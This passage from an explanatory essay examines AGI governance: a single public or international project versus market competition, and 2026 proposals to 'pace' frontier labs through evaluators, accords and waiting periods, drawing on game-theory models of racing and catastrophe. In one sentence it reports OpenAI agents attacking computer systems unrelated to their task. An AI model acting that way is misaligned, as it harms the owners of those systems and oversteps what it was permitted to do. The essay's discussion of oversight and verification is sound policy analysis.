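The current race also concentrates power, in a handful of companies. A public project with legal safeguards could be an improvement if the race is heading for a single winner anyway, but it looks worse if several labs can survive, as they have so far.

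Other countries would probably respond to a single American project. Forethought expects China to pool its own labs and try harder to steal the project's models, so the United States might end up with less of a lead. Soviet spies, for example, copied much of the Manhattan Project's work despite its extreme secrecy, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans.

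An international project might provoke less of a reaction. The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought modelled his plan for one on Intelsat, which several countries founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because most uses of AGI would be commercial, not military or scientific. Intelsat sold a service, and five years after its founding its satellites carried pictures of the first Moon landing around the world.

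In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that a small group of democracies own the project and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes and run the project from day to day, while the other members would influence a limited set of decisions. This arrangement makes American participation more likely but does less to reassure everyone else. China would still face an American-controlled project, with more money and more countries behind it. MacAskill describes the plan as unfinished, and no government has proposed it.

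Rivals have cooperated on narrower technical work before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which in 1988 jointly tested equipment for checking that both kept to a limit on nuclear tests.

Public funding can remove the need for commercial rivalry and still leave countries racing one another. At the Paris summit where the seven countries announced Europe's joint laboratory, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said of competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, gives competition with China as a reason to move quickly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

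### What a single project might miss

The best argument for markets is that nobody knows in advance what a general technology will be used for. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, wanted the transistor for telephone networks. Hearing-aid makers were among the first to sell it to the public, and in 1954 Texas Instruments helped to produce a pocket radio, which AT&T had little reason to develop. Bell had the best researchers in the field, but it missed the transistor's most important use. Engineers at Texas Instruments and another young company, Fairchild, put several transistors on one piece of semiconductor, which led to modern computer chips.

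Similarly, a scientist at CERN invented the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists share information. CERN made it free for anyone to use in 1993, and other people used it to build online shops, newspapers and search engines. In AI, Google published the transformer, but OpenAI discovered how many people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI by selling a coding tool. A single project would have had to think of these products itself, and its managers would have lost little by rejecting them.

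The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz formalised part of this argument in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). Suppose a funder approves 30% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. If an inventor with a good idea can approach four such funders who judge independently, instead of only one, the chance of at least one approval rises from 30% to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

Bad ideas also get more chances. The table assumes that one idea in 20 is good and that a good idea earns $50 billion after costs.

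| | One funder | Four funders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good idea gets money | 30% | 76% |
| Chance that a bad idea gets money | 10% | 34% |
| Average result per idea if a failure costs $2bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn |
| Average result per idea if a failure costs $20bn | −$1.2bn | −$4.6bn |

Having four funders is better as long as a failure costs less than about $5 billion. The case for several funders is therefore strong for new products and early research, and much weaker for the largest data centres. It also depends on the funders disagreeing with each other. If all four believe the same forecast, as telecoms investors did in the 1990s, they will all back the same bad ideas.

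Markets are also better at ending failed projects, because a company loses customers if it builds something they don't want, whereas a government project may continue as long as it has political support. But the US government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation lasted only six years, and investors kept paying for unwanted fibre-optic cable for almost as long.

Private investors miss some opportunities that public funders take. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were unfashionable for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and companies had little interest in them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose team later built AlexNet, kept working on them partly with Canadian public money. The Human Genome Project also began with public funding, eight years before a company thought it could make money from reading the same DNA.

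Forethought suggests that one project could train the models while many companies adapt and sell them. This would keep much of the market's advantage in finding uses for the models, and the transistor spread in roughly this way after 1952. But the companies could build only on the models the project chose to train, and if its managers backed the wrong method, there would be no competitor to try another.

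## Racing under common limits on speed

Governments could limit how fast any lab may advance while leaving the labs separate, rather than merging them into one project. Supporters call this pacing. It would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. The labs would still compete for customers, so each would have reasons to get ahead.

### A race with a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A lab that finishes the takeoff earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize worth as much as the three labs' other business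 combined. A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of an AI system, wipes out all three.

In Gan's model, finishing a month later lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25% because the prize comes later. A lab that waits alone loses another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win. Suppose a month's delay by all three labs would raise their chance of avoiding a catastrophe by 6% (from 50% to 53%, for example). They should all wait, since each would gain 6% and lose 0.25%. But a lab that waits alone achieves only a third of that improvement, so it would gain 2% and lose 2.75%. A lab would slow down by itself only if a month's delay by everyone were worth at least about 8.3%, 33 times the 0.25% that would justify a common rule.

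| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

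The numbers for three racing labs are inputs to Gan's model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had chosen them by judgement. He assumed the 50%, then adjusted the strength of the contest until labs would choose it. The model is therefore no evidence that AI development is 75% likely to end in catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the danger to 3.8%. Labs then spend 0.72% of their compute on capability research and, by his formula, finish in about 48 months.

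In this model, one lab's restraint achieves little because most of the danger comes from the other two. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, which lengthens their takeoff period only from 18 months to about 20. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with about 61% if the rivals hadn't responded. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because at the slow pace each lab would gain by speeding up again.

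Even without a rule, labs would slow down if each published its discoveries immediately. They would all have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and hurrying wouldn't help to win the prize. In practice, open-weight releases come too late to have this effect, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. Gan also assumes that three labs sharing everything advance no faster than one lab making their average effort, but in Burtsev's simulation of AI-driven research, sharing sped up progress a great deal.

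Gan's explanation of the race fails if the danger is small. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed didn't affect who won the prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5–10%, though they didn't ask about his full-speed scenario. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. In that case, spending 50% of compute on research isn't a stable choice at any strength of contest, and at the original strength labs would spend 95%.

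The 69-month figure depends on compute doubling every six months, however slowly the labs advance. By the end, compute would have grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it would be more than a lab's entire stock at the start. If compute didn't grow at all, the same share would take about 76 years, so labs would have to choose a larger share. To keep compute growing, investors would need to keep paying for it while labs held back the models it was meant to produce.

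### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. In their model, safety knowledge advances steadily, and whenever the leader's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

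Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 12% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 8%. Safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow down to match it, each gives up 2% a year of profit growth. If the leader slows down but its rival doesn't, the leader gives up 6%. If the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, the outcome depends on how those losses compare with the yearly risk of disaster:

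- Below 2%, firms race, and pacing can't last.
- Between 2% and 6%, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- Above 6%, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing but may race because neither expects the other to slow down. A public agreement could work by changing those expectations. Faster safety research would also help. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 3%.

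Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a rival finds out about new models only six months after a lab builds them, the lab can race for six months and gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the labs could shorten the delay. Voluntary pacing is more likely to hold in their analysis than in Gan's, mainly because a lab that breaks its promise can expect its rival to speed up too. That threat is probably weaker with several labs, since each may hope that another will keep its promise.

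*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms put more of those resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, as in Tan's model.

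UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution can persuade its competitors to slow down. Gan is less optimistic. He finds that with three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other business. If it is worth less, they speed up.

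### The pacing proposals of 2026

The proposal to slow down came from inside the industry. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, describes an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs needed to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

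Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

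OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

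Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Praising a competitor's essay is very different from agreeing on a release date, but the suit gives labs a reason to avoid discussing the details of a slowdown with each other.

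Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating all cooperation as illegal. He suggests distinguishing limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output. A law that imposed the limit directly would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the labs wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves.

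On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

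Audits could still make the race safer. Gan calculates that if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common speed rule, it would fall to 4%. But without the speed rule, labs would use all their remaining compute for capability research, leaving none to serve customers. Labs in the model can do this because customer revenue doesn't count towards their payoff, whereas real labs would have to keep serving customers to pay their bills.

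In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation on November 30 covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI may help build its successors, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

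Such a waiting period would slow AI development most when it was already very fast. If a new model takes 12 months to build, waiting three months before using it reduces the number of generations per year by 20%. If it takes one month, the same wait reduces the number by 75%. Progress would slow by less than these figures, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

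Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also delayed training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

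### Who would benefit, and who would check

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of seeking rules that protect his company, which had just listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It argues that Anthropic and its associates have close ties to the organisations that would do the auditing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that large labs can afford lawyers and would end up writing the rules.

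Bueno de Mesquita has a more charitable explanation for why companies ask for regulation. A lab may sincerely want to be more careful but be unable to afford it unless its rivals have to be careful too. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since the same rule could make a lab both safer and richer.

A limit can protect the leader or help followers, depending on its design. In Gan's model, every lab slows by the same amount and keeps its place. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader waits while the follower catches up. A ceiling on the most capable models would therefore help followers, while a limit on every lab's rate of improvement would preserve the leader's advantage. Expensive audits would favour large labs under either rule, unless small developers were exempt.

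Verification is difficult because outsiders have to know what a lab is doing before it releases anything. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, and some research is both. A lab could therefore easily relabel projects to evade a limit on the share of compute used for capability research. Inspectors could check a waiting period more easily, though they would still need to see which models researchers were using.

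In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that embedded evaluators have had less access than the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy written risk-report requirements without taking them seriously. But imperfect oversight can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, discovering a breach after one month instead of six reduces the lead a cheating lab can build by five-sixths, which may be enough to deter cheating.

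The hardest objection to answer is that foreign labs wouldn't slow down. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese labs kept theirs, the lead would disappear in a year. It would probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

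A lead of that size is far too small for Gan's 69-month takeoff period, which is more than four years longer than the race. If American labs could delay by only 12 months before somebody overtook them, the best common rule in his model would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, instead of to 6%. That reduction would still matter greatly if the original danger were close to 75%.

Amodei's reply is to slow China down as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing theft and distillation of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would fall far short of a shared limit on speed. The chip restrictions may make an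 agreement harder to reach, since China already sees pacing as a way to hold it back.

Other critics consider pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a pause because he wants AI's benefits, thinks labs can build it safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. If every country agreed to stop, only the last objection would disappear.

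### What slower progress would do to the labs' finances

A speed limit could reduce wasteful spending by weakening the link between money and winning. Weakening that link halved total spending in the three-firm Tullock contest. But labs could still compete for the prize in other ways, such as by cutting prices or hiring salespeople. They might also keep buying chips so they could move quickly when a waiting period ended or the government relaxed the limit.

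A limit also can't save money that labs have already promised to spend, and some of their contracts run into the 2030s. The limit's immediate effect on their finances would depend on what they did with the compute they no longer needed for research. That could be a lot of compute, since at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers, according to Gan's companion paper.

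Suppose a lab owes $60 billion a year for compute and has $10 billion of other costs. It uses $18 billion worth of the compute to serve customers and the rest for research. Customers pay it $54 billion, so it loses $16 billion a year. A speed limit then frees $14 billion worth of research compute.

| What happens to the freed compute | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| New customers use it and pay the usual price | $96bn | $26bn |
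| New customers use it, but lower prices leave revenue unchanged | $54bn | −$16bn |
| It stays idle, and a fifth of revenue goes to followers that catch up | $43bn | −$27bn |
| The lab hasn't ordered it yet and cancels its plans | $54bn | −$2bn |

A lab with more customers than it can serve could benefit greatly from a slowdown, because it could use the freed compute to serve them. In its share prospectus, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand had historically exceeded capacity, but it also warned that it might be left with leased equipment that didn't suit its needs. A common limit would free compute at every lab, so prices would probably fall further than if only one lab slowed down.

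The labs' suppliers would lose sales as the labs spent less, and indebted suppliers could fail even if the labs became more profitable. Pacing could therefore prevent some over-investment but still trigger part of the bust that people feared over-investment would cause.

Expensive borrowing gives a company more reason to hurry. Gan assumes that labs discount future money at only 3% a year, so a payoff that arrives after 69 months instead of 18 loses 12% of its value. The same delay would remove a third of the value at 10% a year, and nearly half at 17%, which is close to the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in early December. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when firms are patient.

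A company close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from a catastrophe. Suppose a lab will be worth $200 billion if it survives, and breaking a promise to slow down adds a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the lab is financially secure, breaking the promise lowers its expected value from $200 billion to $190 billion, so it should keep the promise unless moving faster would bring in more than $10 billion of new business. But suppose the lab has a 50% chance of going bankrupt if it keeps the promise and a 20% chance if it releases a better model early. Breaking the promise then raises the lab's expected value to its shareholders from $100 billion to $152 billion.

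Anthropic could easily afford its six-week delay, since it had ample cash even before its share listing and had recently been short of compute to serve its customers. A longer delay, or one that began while customers were leaving, would be a much better test of its commitment.

OpenAI would find a long delay harder. In September, Altman postponed its share listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it sought more money from private investors. Staying private may protect it from some short-term pressure, but those investors also expect growth. At its third-quarter rate of operating loss, another six weeks of delay would cost about $6 billion, which OpenAI could afford, but a year would cost $54 billion. Its revenue then stalled, and a lab has most to gain from releasing a better model quickly when its revenue has stalled.

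A legal limit would help a struggling lab resist that temptation, because investors couldn't move their money to an American rival that was free to go faster. The lab would still have to pay its bills, though. Two years' notice would let labs order less compute before the limit took effect, but it would also give them two more years to race.
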